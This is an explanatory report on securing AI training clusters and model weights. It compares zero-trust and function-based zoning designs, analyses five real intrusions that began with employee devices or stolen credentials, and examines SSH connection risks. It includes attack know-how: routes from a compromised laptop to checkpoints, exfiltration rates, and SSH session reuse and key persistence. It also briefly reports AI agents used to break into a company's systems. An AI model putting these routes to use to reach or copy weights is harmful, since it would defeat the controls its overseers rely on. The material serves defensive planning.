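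Defenders of zero trust can argue that conventional networks also have central targets, such as firewalls and staff directories, and that a company can guard a few central systems better than hundreds of scattered ones. NIST recommends dedicated administrator accounts for the systems that hold the access rules, and a log of every change for auditors to review. Google avoided relying on a single authority. An attacker who stole the key that signs device certificates could forge a certificate, but the gateways would reject it until a separate inventory listed the device. To survive outages, Google kept local copies of its data and set up repair routes that did not depend on the proxy.

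Central control lets a company respond quickly in an emergency. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plugins shipped with Chrome, Google's staff wrote one rule that sent outdated browsers to an update page, and it took effect across the company within 30 minutes. An attacker with the same authority could presumably open access just as quickly. A company can contain that damage by giving its research environment a separate identity system, though this is less convenient.

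### A compromised laptop that passes

Malware on a researcher's running laptop is a more direct problem. It can use the key in the laptop's security chip, though it cannot copy the key out, and it can act through the researcher's open sessions. The inventory may still list the device as healthy. If it does, every step in the sequence above succeeds. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials and the company's own device may reach whatever the account is allowed to reach.

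Advocates of zero trust reply that an attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop gets only the access that researcher has. If the researcher is allowed to use the notebook server but not the scheduler, build runner or monitoring server, the laptop's four connections shrink to one. A policy engine that tracks usage might also block a sudden request for forty checkpoints from a researcher who normally opens one. These limits reduce the attacker's access, but in the example facility the remaining connection starts the shortest route to the weights. Zero trust removes access that people don't need, and some researchers do need to open checkpoints. For them, protection has to come from expiring permissions, limits on output or a different way of doing the analysis.

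### Equipment that cannot check identity

Some equipment cannot support these checks. A BMC that accepts the older IPMI protocol, for example, cannot query a policy engine to find out whether an administrator's laptop has its latest patches. Google had a similar problem with third-party software that could not present certificates, so it sent that software's traffic through encrypted tunnels that the proxy had to authorize. Google also made exceptions for devices on which certificates were impractical, and could put them in a separate tier.

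For older systems, Rose and colleagues suggest placing one gateway in front of a whole group. An administrator would pass the identity checks at the gateway and then reach the BMCs behind it. The gateway cannot control traffic between the machines behind it, so if every BMC in a SuperPOD sat behind one gateway, an attacker who took over one BMC could try the others without facing another check.

Zero-trust systems have therefore kept network boundaries in practice. Google's system assigned devices to separate virtual networks according to their condition and quarantined those that lost their trusted status. *Capability 5.1*, guidance from the US National Security Agency for the military's zero-trust program, combines detailed access rules and temporary privileges with network segmentation. An operator would need to divide the BMC network behind the gateway, or set its switches to block traffic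 between BMCs.

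## The case for zones by function

An operator dividing up the BMC network has to decide where the divisions go and what may cross them. Advocates of zones by function want the operator to make those decisions for the whole facility, preferably before building it. They argue that systems with different jobs need different rules. A login server has to accept connections from hundreds of researchers, while a cooling pump should accept commands from almost no one and must keep running even when the login server is down. A single policy would be too loose for the pump or too strict for the login server. The operator should therefore group systems by what they do, list every connection between the groups, record a reason for each and block everything else. An attacker who takes over one machine can then leave its zone only through a connection the operator already knows about.

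Supercomputing centers and industrial plants each have a written method for zoning networks by function. An AI facility resembles both because it is a supercomputer attached to a large power and cooling plant.

### Four zones from supercomputing

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which NIST published as SP 800-223, divides a supercomputer into four zones and describes the threats to each. NIST then adapted its general catalog of security controls to the same zones in SP 800-234, an *overlay*, meaning a set of adjustments for one kind of system. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out in May 2026, with added guidance on 60 controls. The last column of this table gives some of the rules that the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), proposed a year earlier.

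| Zone | Contents | Main threats | Rules in the overlay draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login, file-transfer and web portal servers | Password guessing, session hijacking, denial of service, malicious downloads | Open to all authorized users; their connections from outside must enter here |
| Management | Schedulers, configuration systems, logs, hardware controls | Takeover of privileged programs that act on users' behalf | Only administrators may log in, by a path separate from the users' path |
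| Computing | Compute servers and the fast network between them | Leaks between users who share servers, escapes from containers, faulty user software | Users may reach only the servers that the scheduler assigned to them |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems and archives | Leaks, corruption or deletion of data, disk failure | Only administrators may log in; users get files through the file system's interface |

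The rule about outside connections would change the example facility most, because the laptop there connects directly to four servers. NIST's plan puts the scheduler in the management zone, where it accepts requests only from machines inside the perimeter, so a researcher would first log in to the access zone and submit jobs from there.

Storage needs particular care. Mounting a file system attaches it to a machine so that its files appear there like local ones. Guo and colleagues explain that on most supercomputers, the operating system of each attached machine enforces the file permissions. An attacker who mounts the storage on a machine they control can therefore read and change everything on it. Because of this, Guo and colleagues advise against mounting a file system outside its security boundary unless its protocol properly authenticates users.

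The overlay builds on NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems. Many universities and government laboratories can therefore use it, but an AI company that expects state attackers would have to add further controls.

NIST is now extending the four zones to AI. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) give the access zone a larger role than it has in a supercomputer, because it also contains the gateway that receives requests from a model's users. They suggest that some high-security facilities could limit the rate of data through their entry and exit gateways, which is similar to RAND's output limits. They leave power and cooling controls to a separate effort. NIST released a new draft of its general guide to operational technology on September 21, 2026 (*News & Updates*), but pumps and breakers already have their own standard.

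### The industrial method

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems. As Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains, its zones can follow physical or functional groupings, and every asset has to be in one. Part 3-2 of the series is about drawing the zones, and ISAGCA, the cybersecurity alliance of the standards body ISA, sets out its seven steps. Applied to the example facility, with a building management system added for power and cooling, they go like this:

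1. Define the system under consideration. ISA includes its perimeter and access points, which here are the laptop's four connections and the link to the internet.
2. Make an initial risk assessment. The worst outcomes are probably the theft of a checkpoint and a loss of cooling while the GPUs are running.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
4. Compare the initial risk with the risk that the organization will tolerate. If the risk is low enough, the operator can skip the next step. The theft of a valuable model would exceed almost any company's limit.
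5. Assess each zone and conduit in detail. The operator lists who might attack, how capable they are, how they could get in and which assets they could affect, and then sets a target security level.
6. Document the security requirements, along with the assumptions and constraints behind them.
7. Get the asset owner's approval. The person who answers for the loss then has to accept the remaining risk, which an engineer might otherwise accept unnoticed while editing a firewall rule.

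The target levels run from SL1, for accidental or casual misuse, to SL4, for skilled and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. According to ISA (2020), the operator matches the target for each zone with the capability levels in part 3-3. If a pump controller is capable of SL2 but its zone's target is SL3, the operator has to choose a different controller or add protection in front of the existing one.

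These levels are unrelated to RAND's, though both are abbreviated "SL", and no formula converts one scale into the other. RAND grades a whole organization, whereas each 62443 level applies to a single zone or conduit, and a facility normally has several. A cooling zone with a 62443 target of SL3 could therefore belong to a laboratory at RAND's SL2.

An older scheme, the *Purdue model*, arranges a plant's systems in layers by their distance from the physical process. Pumps and valves are at level 0, the controllers that operate them at level 1, and the operators' screens at level 2. Systems for the whole site are at level 3, and business systems such as email are at levels 4 and 5. Traffic should pass only between neighboring layers, and many plants add a buffer zone between levels 3 and 4, so an office computer never contacts a pump controller directly. The model suits the cooling plant well,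 but GPU servers have no obvious layer because they are neither office computers nor machine controllers. In NVIDIA's later design, the IT systems can also request different cooling temperatures from the building system.

### The example facility in zones

NIST's four zones cover most of the example facility, but not the corporate network. The notebook server belongs in the access zone, the scheduler and monitoring server in the management zone, the GPU nodes in the computing zone and the checkpoints in the storage zone.

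The build runner, the BMCs and the building management system each need their own zone. The build runner can't go in the management zone, because it executes researchers' code and the overlay draft keeps ordinary users' software out of that zone. It also produces software for every GPU node, which gives it too much power for the access zone. The BMCs would normally belong in the management zone, but the scheduler there receives requests from researchers, and those requests should never reach a BMC. According to NIST's guide, configuration systems are often open to fewer administrators than the rest of the management zone, which is some precedent for a stricter area within it. The building management system needs its own zone because its staff, equipment and worst case are different.

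The operator can now write the table of permitted conduits. The table has separate entries for which system opens a connection and which way the data moves, because the two often differ. For example, a monitoring server opens a connection to receive readings.

| Conduit | Initiator | Accepts the connection | Protocol | Direction of data | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Researcher's laptop (corporate) | Notebook server (access) | HTTPS | Both ways | Write code, see results |
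| B | Notebook server (access) | Scheduler and monitoring server (management) | HTTPS | Requests to management, status back | Submit jobs, view dashboards |
| C | Notebook server (access) | Build runner (build) | Git over SSH | Code to build runner | Propose code changes |
| D | Build runner (build) | Listed internet sites | HTTPS | Packages to build runner | Fetch outside software |
| E | GPU nodes (computing) | Build runner (build) | HTTPS | Signed packages to nodes | Install software |
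| F | Scheduler and monitoring server (management) | GPU nodes (computing) | Scheduler's own protocol, HTTPS | Orders to nodes, readings back | Run jobs, collect performance data |
| G | GPU nodes (computing) | Checkpoint storage (storage) | File system's own protocol | Both ways | Load and save checkpoints |
| H | GPU nodes (computing) | Notebook server (access) | HTTPS | Results to notebook server, at most 1 GB a day in total | Return results |
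| I | Administrator's laptop (corporate) | Administrators' gateway (management) | SSH inside a VPN | Both ways | Maintain the cluster |
| J | Gateway and monitoring server (management) | BMCs (hardware control) | Redfish over HTTPS | Commands from the gateway only, readings back | Repair servers, read temperatures |
| K | Monitoring server (management) | Relay server (facility controls) | Encrypted MQTT | Leak notices to facility controls, cooling readings back | Isolate a leaking rack |

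Redfish is the newer, web-based protocol for controlling server hardware, and MQTT is a protocol for short messages between machines. Some of the original connections now run in the opposite direction. In conduit E, for example, the GPU nodes fetch signed packages from the build runner, so the runner doesn't need a login on the nodes.

The table omits the link from each BMC to its own server because it runs across the server's board, where nobody can put a firewall. The operator's main way to limit what BMCs do to the servers is to limit who can reach the BMCs.

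The first refused connection in the table runs from the notebook server to checkpoint storage, which gave the attacker the shortest route to the weights. The storage might rely on the notebook server to enforce file permissions, in which case an attacker with full control of that server could read every team's checkpoints. Researchers can instead submit their analysis as a job and receive the results over conduit H, though this is slower and they can't browse a checkpoint interactively. Refusing the connection is also stricter than NIST's plan, which lets users reach their data through login servers. An operator whose checkpoints are worth little could reasonably keep the connection.

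The rules in the table also block any connection from office laptops to the facility controls. If facilities staff could adjust the cooling from their desks, one successful phishing email could give an attacker the same controls. Some older industrial protocols, such as Modbus, have no way to check who sent a command, so any machine that can reach a controller using one of them can operate it. Staff can follow temperatures on the dashboards and make changes at a workstation inside the zone. Having to get to that workstation would delay them in an emergency at night, and an operator who cannot accept the delay could add a gateway like the one in conduit I.

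### Change, weak members and misuse

Factories can run for years with the same equipment, but training clusters change all the time. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the densest AI data centers, and researchers keep adding new tools. The overlay draft suggests quarterly reviews of what the access and management zones allow, and reviews of the other zones at least once a year. If staff add one connection a week, about a dozen will accumulate between quarterly reviews.

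Defenders of the method reply that the table lists zones, not individual machines, so a replacement GPU server gets the computing zone's rules as soon as it joins. Operators can also generate firewall rules directly from the table, so that the firewalls block any unlisted connection and an engineer who wants one has to ask for it. This seems a good answer for replacement machines, but it is weaker for new tools, because an engineer whose training run is stalled by a blocked connection will want a broad exception immediately, and a tired colleague may well grant it.

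A zone's outer boundary does not stop attacks between machines inside it. Guo and colleagues warn that root access (full administrative control) on one compute server may amount to root access throughout the supercomputer, depending on how its administrators have configured it. They also say that operators cannot effectively separate administrative control of the storage from control of the computers it serves. One badly patched GPU node could then expose every checkpoint, even if computing and storage are nominally separate zones.

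One remedy is to make zones smaller, for example by giving each project its own group of nodes. Another is to encrypt each user's or group's files with a separate key, which Guo and colleagues recommend where possible, although a node running a job still needs the key to that job's files. The overlay draft adds that privileges in one zone may not carry over automatically to another. But smaller zones mean more decisions about which zones to connect. The example facility and the corporate network make eight zones, with 28 possible pairs, of which the table connects only ten. Twenty zones would have 190 pairs. A training run that uses every GPU also needs all of them in one zone until it ends.

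The hardest problem is that attackers can use permitted conduits. An attacker with the researcher's laptop can still open the notebook page over conduit A and submit a job over B. The scheduler starts the job over F, the job reads a checkpoint over G, and its output comes back over H. The route is longer than before, but every step is in the table, so the attacker still doesn't need to exploit any software flaws.

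Advocates answer that a known conduit gives the operator a place to set limits. With a cap of 1 GB a day, the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint would take 500 days to leave over conduit H. Without the cap, a 10 Gb/s connection could carry it in under seven minutes. The cap serves much the same purpose as the outbound limit on the Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft, but on an otherwise ordinary network.

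A list of conduits therefore protects the weights only if the operator also restricts what each conduit carries, and supercomputing centers are often lax about this. Firewalls slow large transfers, so file-transfer servers often sit in a *Science DMZ*, a part of the network designed for moving large datasets without passing them through a firewall. The overlay draft allows operators to inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues unhindered, which can reveal a theft but cannot stop it. The draft also gives the computing zone the lowest priority for logging, to protect performance. That may suit a cluster that runs climate simulations, but at an AI company the malicious job would run in that zone, so the operator should at least record which jobs open which checkpoints.

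### Where the three views part

In practice, people combine these approaches. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust within the four zones, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, names zones and conduits as a main focus of its zero-trust guide for operational technology. The disagreements are about particular design decisions.

One question is whether a researcher's interactive session should ever reach the weights. Supporters of isolation would forbid it. Under zero trust, a researcher with the right permission and a laptop that passes security checks may open a checkpoint. The zone method requires a risk assessment, and two competent operators could reach opposite answers.

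They also disagree about how far to trust a user after login. The overlay draft requires a second factor to enter a supercomputer but lets operators waive it for later connections between internal machines under the same identity. It notes that operators often never require users to sign in again during a session, because a fresh check could interrupt a long job. Advocates of zero trust would call this the same mistake as trusting everyone behind the office firewall. Whether it matters much depends on how often intruders take over open sessions and what they do next.

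Sources disagree about what counts as a boundary. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend several separate physical networks, whereas NVIDIA runs two management networks over shared switches. There is a similar dispute about accounts, because an attacker who steals a login that works on both the corporate network and the cluster can enter through a permitted conduit.

The last disagreement is about whether anyone can keep an accurate list of connections in a facility that changes every week. The zone method depends on that list. Zero trust depends on it less because gateways check each request separately, but someone still has to keep the permissions and device records up to date. An enclave has so few connections that a small team could check them all by hand.

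## How far attackers got from an employee's device

Unless researchers work only in hardened rooms, a facility needs some path from staff laptops to the cluster. How much traffic the operator should allow on that path depends on what it assumes about the corporate network. A cautious operator assumes that an attacker already controls that network, including staff accounts, email and chat. This assumption rules out conveniences such as approving access requests over chat.

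Five companies have described intrusions in enough detail to show how far the attackers got. Four of the intrusions began with malware on a device that an employee or contractor used. The fifth, at Cloudflare, began with credentials stolen from a supplier, and Cloudflare's internal limits largely held. None of the attackers was after model weights, so it is more useful to compare how they moved than what they took.

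### LastPass

LastPass sells a password manager that keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022, intruders took over two employees' computers, and both takeovers contributed to the theft of customer backups. The fullest account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company about £1.2 million.

One of the computers the LastPass intruder broke into was a software developer's company laptop. LastPass never found out how, partly because the intruder hid the evidence and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. After the developer signed in with a second factor, the intruder used the open session to enter the development environment and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. LastPass noticed on August 11, when the intruder tried commands that the developer's account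 had no permission to run. The environment held no customer data, but the stolen code included an encrypted copy of the key that protected the customer backups.

To download the backups, an attacker also needed a second key to decrypt the first and an access key for Amazon's cloud. Only four senior engineers had the decryption key, which they kept in their work vaults in LastPass's own product. On August 12, an attacker got into one of these engineers' home computers through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. A keylogger, which records typing, captured the engineer's master password. The attacker then got past the second factor with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the browser as trusted.

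LastPass protected its internal network fairly well by requiring remote employees to use a company laptop, the company VPN and a second factor. But employees could open their work vaults over the internet from any computer, so the attacker never had to enter that network. My TechDecisions, a technology news site, reports that the decryption keys were also on a segregated platform that coordinated the backups. The copies of the keys in the engineers' vaults made that segregation much less useful.

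LastPass replaced the Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18. On August 20, the attacker exported the engineer's vault, which presumably contained the new keys. LastPass thought the stolen backup key was safe because it was encrypted.

The attacker copied backup data between August 19 and September 22, and took the customer vaults in the last two weeks of that period, according to Alberta OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator. On September 15, LastPass's chief executive announced that there was no evidence that the laptop intrusion had exposed customer data. The first alert about the cloud storage came on October 15, after the copying had ended. It went to a mailing list with one LastPass employee on it. The other recipients worked for a sister company and were unsure who should respond. The security team heard about the alert on November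 2, which was 82 days after the attacker took over the home computer.

Encryption limited the damage at LastPass, which doesn't hold customers' master passwords. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted the passwords in the stolen vaults, but the thief could read names, email addresses and the addresses of saved websites. Model weights rarely have equivalent protection, because the company has to decrypt them to run the model.

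LastPass rebuilt its development environment, gave employees physical security keys and, in May 2023, banned them from opening personal and work vaults with the same password. It finished giving everyone company-owned devices in December 2024. The ICO accepts that company-owned devices would not have removed the risk, since the developer was already using a company laptop. It also has no proof that the same people carried out both intrusions. In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), attributes both to one attacker who used information from the developer's laptop to choose the next target.

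### CircleCI

CircleCI automatically builds and tests software for other companies, which store credentials for their own systems with it. In its incident report, CircleCI traces the intrusion to malware that infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022. The company's antivirus software did not detect the malware, which stole the cookie for a session the engineer had already authenticated with a second factor. This let the attacker act as the engineer from another computer.

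That was enough to reach production because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems. On December 22, the attacker copied customers' tokens, keys and other stored settings. CircleCI had encrypted the data on disk, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program.

CircleCI did not report any boundary that stopped the attacker between the laptop and this data. A customer alerted the company on December 29, thirteen days after the infection and a week after the theft. On January 4, CircleCI cut off production access for nearly all employees. It later limited that access to a small number of people, required extra authentication from them and planned to make permissions expire sooner.

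The attacker's internet addresses belonged to data centers and VPN providers, which suggests that the requests did not come through the engineer's laptop. A gateway that also required the laptop's device key, as Google's does, would probably have rejected the copied session.

### Safe{Wallet} and Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit protected its reserves with Safe{Wallet}, a service that lets several people jointly approve transfers. *Bit ByBit*, the security company Elastic's reconstruction of the attack, dates the first compromise to February 4, 2025, when a Safe developer ran a malicious program on a Mac. Someone had probably deceived the developer over a messaging app. The next day, the attackers used the developer's active session tokens to enter Safe's Amazon cloud environment.

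Safe required a second factor every 12 hours for this kind of access, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The attackers tried and failed to get access that didn't depend on the developer's sessions, though accounts differ on what they tried. Elastic describes an attempt to register their own second-factor device, while heise online reports attempts to create their own Amazon account. They had to work during the developer's hours instead, taking over sessions that were still valid.

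The 12-hour limit inconvenienced the attackers but did not stop them. Ledger Insights, a financial technology publication, reports that they spent 12 days studying the environment before changing the code of Safe's web interface on February 17. The new code affected only Bybit. Four days later, Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the attackers stole about $1.5 billion.

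Bybit's multiple-signature requirement, which should have protected against one dishonest or compromised employee, failed because the signers all relied on the same altered interface. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* cites early findings by the security firm Sygnia that the attack came from Safe's cloud infrastructure and did not directly involve Bybit's devices. An approval rule for model weights would have the same weakness if every approver read requests through one web page that an attacker could change.

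The theft seems to have revealed the intrusion, 17 days after the developer ran the program. Safe later said it had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Safe's investigation attributed the attack to a North Korean group that had erased traces of its activity. Some details of how the group took over the laptop may therefore never be known.

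### Uber

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware on a contractor's personal device likely exposed the contractor's work password, which the attacker then bought on the dark web. The attacker repeatedly tried to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in Slack, the company's chat service, and G-Suite, Google's office software. The attacker downloaded chat messages and information from an invoice-management tool, and opened Uber's private dashboard of reported security flaws. Uber does not explain how one contractor's account led to the others. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) attributes the wider access to scripts containing administrator passwords on an internal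 network share, which is plausible but not confirmed in Uber's update.

As of September 19, 2022, four days after announcing the incident, Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached the production systems behind its apps or the databases of sensitive user information. Its investigation was still going on. Uber did not say how long detection took, only that monitoring let its teams "quickly identify the issue". The attacker also posted a message in a company-wide Slack channel, which would have been hard to miss. Uber reset or blocked affected accounts, replaced keys for many internal services, stopped changes to its code and tightened its multi-factor authentication rules.

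### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a global network that delivers and protects websites. In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, which provides sign-in services to other companies, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them but left one service token and three accounts used by software, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes what the attacker did with these four credentials.

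The attacker started probing on November 14 and failed to sign in to Cloudflare's Okta system or its customer dashboard. They used the service token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then used one of the software accounts to open the company's wiki and bug tracker, where the account had administrator rights. The attacker searched for terms such as "secret" and "remote access", created a normal-looking user account and installed a program for controlling the server remotely. They viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and downloaded 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the copies left the company, so it assumed they had.

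One of the stolen accounts gave the attacker access to an Amazon environment, but Cloudflare had separated it from its global network and customer data. The attacker also tried and failed to access the build system, the release system and a console server in a São Paulo data center that was not yet in use. Prince and colleagues say the attacker could try to access the console server because of a "non-enforced ACL", a network access rule that existed but had no effect. A second control blocked the attempt, making up for the broken network boundary.

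An automated alert went off on November 23, nine days after the first probe, when the attacker added the stolen account to an administrators' group. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later, but the attacker's last known activity came almost 19 hours after the alert. The company then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, physically separated its test systems and examined 4,893 machines. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

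Prince and colleagues credit the outcome to Cloudflare's access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys, and present it as a success for zero trust. Cloudflare sells zero-trust products, so it has an interest in this reading, but an outside investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. One weakness in the design was that the gateway accepted a stolen token belonging to a piece of software. Software cannot touch a security key, so companies often give it a long-lived secret that works for anyone who has it.

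### Cathedral's claim and Microsoft's lost key

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the claim from the *Washington Post*. Cathedral says the agents exploited flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

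Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but said Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, after spending days on a failed attempt to break into Anthropic's own software. The two accounts of how long the attack took could both be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attack. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

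Neither side's statements, as Tangermann relays them, mention model weights or research clusters. Cathedral benefits if the intrusion sounds serious and Anthropic benefits if it sounds minor, so it would take an independent account to settle how serious it was. That depends largely on which IT systems Cathedral reached. A list of office equipment would be of little use to a thief, but a tool that resets employees' passwords could open a path to the cluster. Cathedral got in through an outside supplier's software, as in the July intrusion through OpenAI's forum host, so better-protected laptops would not have prevented it.

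In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read customers' email. Microsoft first proposed that the key had left production in a crash dump (a copy of a failed program's memory) that ended up on the corporate network, where an engineer's compromised account could reach it. It later said it had not found a dump containing the key. Nobody has publicly established how the key got out, so the case can't show that attackers got from a corporate account into production.

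### Credentials against firewalls

| Company | First foothold | What extended the access | Furthest point reached | What held | Foothold to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass | Developer's work laptop; engineer's home computer | Keys in code and in a password vault | Backups of customer data | Encryption of customers' passwords | 82 days from the home computer |
| CircleCI | Engineer's work laptop | Copied session, right to create production tokens | Customers' credentials | No barrier reported | 13 days |
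| Safe | Developer's Mac | Active cloud sessions | Code of the web interface, then Bybit's money | Block on registering the attackers' own access | 17 days, through the theft |
| Uber | Contractor's personal device (likely) | Bought password, accepted sign-in request, other employees' accounts | Chat, office software, invoice tool | Production, as far as Uber had found | No figure given |
| Cloudflare | Credentials stolen at a supplier | Token and software accounts that nobody had replaced | Wiki, bug tracker, source code | Global network and customer data | 9 days from the first probe |

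In all five cases, attackers used working credentials or sessions to move forward. No victim names a missing firewall as the main cause, though Cloudflare comes closest by reporting an ineffective access rule. Attackers obtained LastPass's backups despite its guarded internal network because the keys to them were kept outside that network.

A firewall that let only the company's own network reach LastPass's cloud storage might have stopped an attacker who had just the stolen keys. CircleCI recommends that its customers similarly limit connections to known addresses. This works against an attacker who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere, but less well against one who sends requests through an employee's compromised laptop.

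For an AI facility, a table of permitted connections is incomplete without a list of credentials. Suppose a researcher in the example facility saves a cloud storage key in a notebook so that a script can copy checkpoints to a backup. Anyone who reads the notebook can then use the key to reach the backup, even though no firewall rule has changed. The operator therefore needs to know which credentials open each zone and where people have stored copies of them.

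The detection times also suggest how strict an output limit needs to be. The 13 days that CircleCI's attacker had would be more than enough to remove the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint at 10 Mb/s, and LastPass's 82 days would be enough even at 1 Mb/s. Under the zone design's cap of 1 GB a day, an attacker would get about a sixth of the copy in 82 days. A long transfer at the maximum rate might attract attention sooner than these intrusions did, but an operator would be unwise to count on it. Without a cap, an attacker could remove the whole copy even within the 35 minutes that Cloudflare took to respond.

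### How much to treat as lost

These cases strongly support assuming that any single laptop is compromised, even a well-managed one. CircleCI's engineer and LastPass's developer both used company laptops and two-factor authentication. In three of the four intrusions that began on a device, attackers stole something the company or its customers badly needed to protect.

A stricter approach assumes that the whole corporate network is compromised. The best evidence for it is the Uber breach, in which one contractor's login led to several employees' accounts and elevated permissions in the company's chat service. An attacker with that access could read how staff request access, impersonate the IT department and perhaps approve requests. OpenAI's 2024 rule that several people must approve access to weights would offer little protection if the attacker controlled several approvers' accounts. Approvers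 could confirm each request with a physical key, in a system that does not depend on corporate accounts or chat. This seems worth the inconvenience for a company's most valuable checkpoints, though probably not for every experiment.

An operator can prepare for attackers taking over its corporate network by limiting what employees' laptops can access, so that an attacker who controls one can do only limited damage. The laptops can stay connected. The Cloudflare breach shows that such limits can work even after an attacker has gained administrator rights on an internal server, although the company was also lucky that the four forgotten credentials did not give access to anything more important.

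The sample has serious biases, however. LastPass and CircleCI had to warn customers, Uber's attacker announced the intrusion to the whole company, and Bybit lost too much money to keep the theft quiet. A company that finds malware on a laptop and wipes the machine an hour later has little reason to publish a report. Five disclosed breaches can't show how often a compromised laptop leads to a disaster, and the real proportion is probably much lower than three in four. The sample also covers only cases that involve employees' devices or credentials, which leaves out other ways in, such as the malicious software update in the SolarWinds attack. Attackers can also use accounts that don't belong to a current employee, as the Russian group Midnight Blizzard did when it entered Microsoft through an old test account.

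The opposite bias, that undetected thefts go unreported, may matter more for model weights. Customers' stolen keys eventually appear in someone else's logs, and missing money is noticed immediately. A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place and can run the copy privately, so the laboratory might never discover the theft.

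## Where researchers connect: desktops, remote editors and notebooks

If any laptop may be compromised, the way its owner connects to the cluster matters a lot. A researcher might open a terminal over SSH, use a code editor that does its work in the cluster, run a notebook in the browser, or use a *virtual desktop*, a complete desktop that runs inside the facility and sends the laptop a picture of its screen. In the zoned version of the example facility, conduit A carries only notebook traffic, but an operator could use any of the other three methods instead.

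Malware on a researcher's laptop can act as the researcher during an open session, whichever connection method the operator picks. The methods differ in how much data the malware can take out, whether the attacker can return after the researcher disconnects, and what a compromised machine in the cluster can do to the laptop. Attacks from the cluster on the laptop are easy to overlook, but they give an intruder who entered the cluster through, say, a malicious software package a route to the corporate network.

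### SSH from a laptop

With SSH, the terminal window runs on the laptop and the commands run on a login server. Text crosses the boundary in both directions, and files can too, because the standard copying tools use the same connection.

An attacker on a researcher's laptop during a live session may not need the researcher's password or second factor. OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the manual for the OpenSSH client, describes a setting that lets new sessions reuse an existing connection. This saves researchers from signing in repeatedly, but malware on the laptop can use it to open sessions without signing in. SSH also offers *port forwarding*, which carries other programs' traffic through the connection. In its most flexible form, it lets the laptop reach anything the login server can reach, which might include the scheduler, the dashboards and, if no firewall rule prevents it, the BMCs.

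Turning off port forwarding on the login server does little to prevent this. The server's manual, *sshd_config(5)*, warns that doing so "does not improve security" unless users also lose the ability to run commands, because they can install their own forwarding software. The operator needs a firewall that limits where the login server may connect.

When the researcher closes the terminal, the connection can stay open in the background, and one setting keeps it open indefinitely. The attacker may also have left programs running on the server, or added a key to the list of keys it accepts for the researcher's account. By default this list is a file in the researcher's home directory, so anyone acting as the researcher can usually edit it. An added key would let the attacker sign in from any computer that can reach the server. To prevent this, an administrator can make the server ignore the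 file and look up keys centrally, or require a second factor along with the key.

A compromised login server has few ways to attack the laptop through a plain terminal, but *agent forwarding* adds some. The ssh-agent program holds the researcher's private keys in memory and uses them to approve sign-ins. Forwarding lets software on the login server send requests to the agent on the laptop, so the researcher can sign in to another machine from that server without copying keys. An intruder with administrator rights on the login server can't copy the keys this way, but can sign in elsewhere as the researcher while the connection lasts. In the 2022 article *SSH agent restriction*, OpenSSH developer Miller says attackers frequently exploit forwarded agents. He recommends ProxyJump, which passes the connection through an intermediate machine without letting that machine use the keys. ProxyJump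 needs port forwarding, so an operator who disables all forwarding on the intermediate machine also blocks this safer method.

Since version 8.9, OpenSSH has let users restrict a key to named destinations. A researcher could limit a key to the login server and, through it, one GPU node. An intruder on the login server could still use the key for that node, but not for the rest of the cluster. The restriction works only if every program involved handles it correctly. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-39832*, an SSH library for the Go programming language silently dropped such restrictions when it added a key to a remote agent.

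Agent forwarding has also exposed the laptop itself. The security company Qualys found a flaw that let an attacker run commands through a forwarded agent, and demonstrated it on two versions of Ubuntu Desktop (Abbasi, 2023, *CVE-2023-38408*). According to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38408*, the commands would run on the researcher's laptop with the researcher's permissions. OpenSSH fixed the flaw in July 2023, and its client leaves agent forwarding off by default.

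### Remote editors and their tunnels

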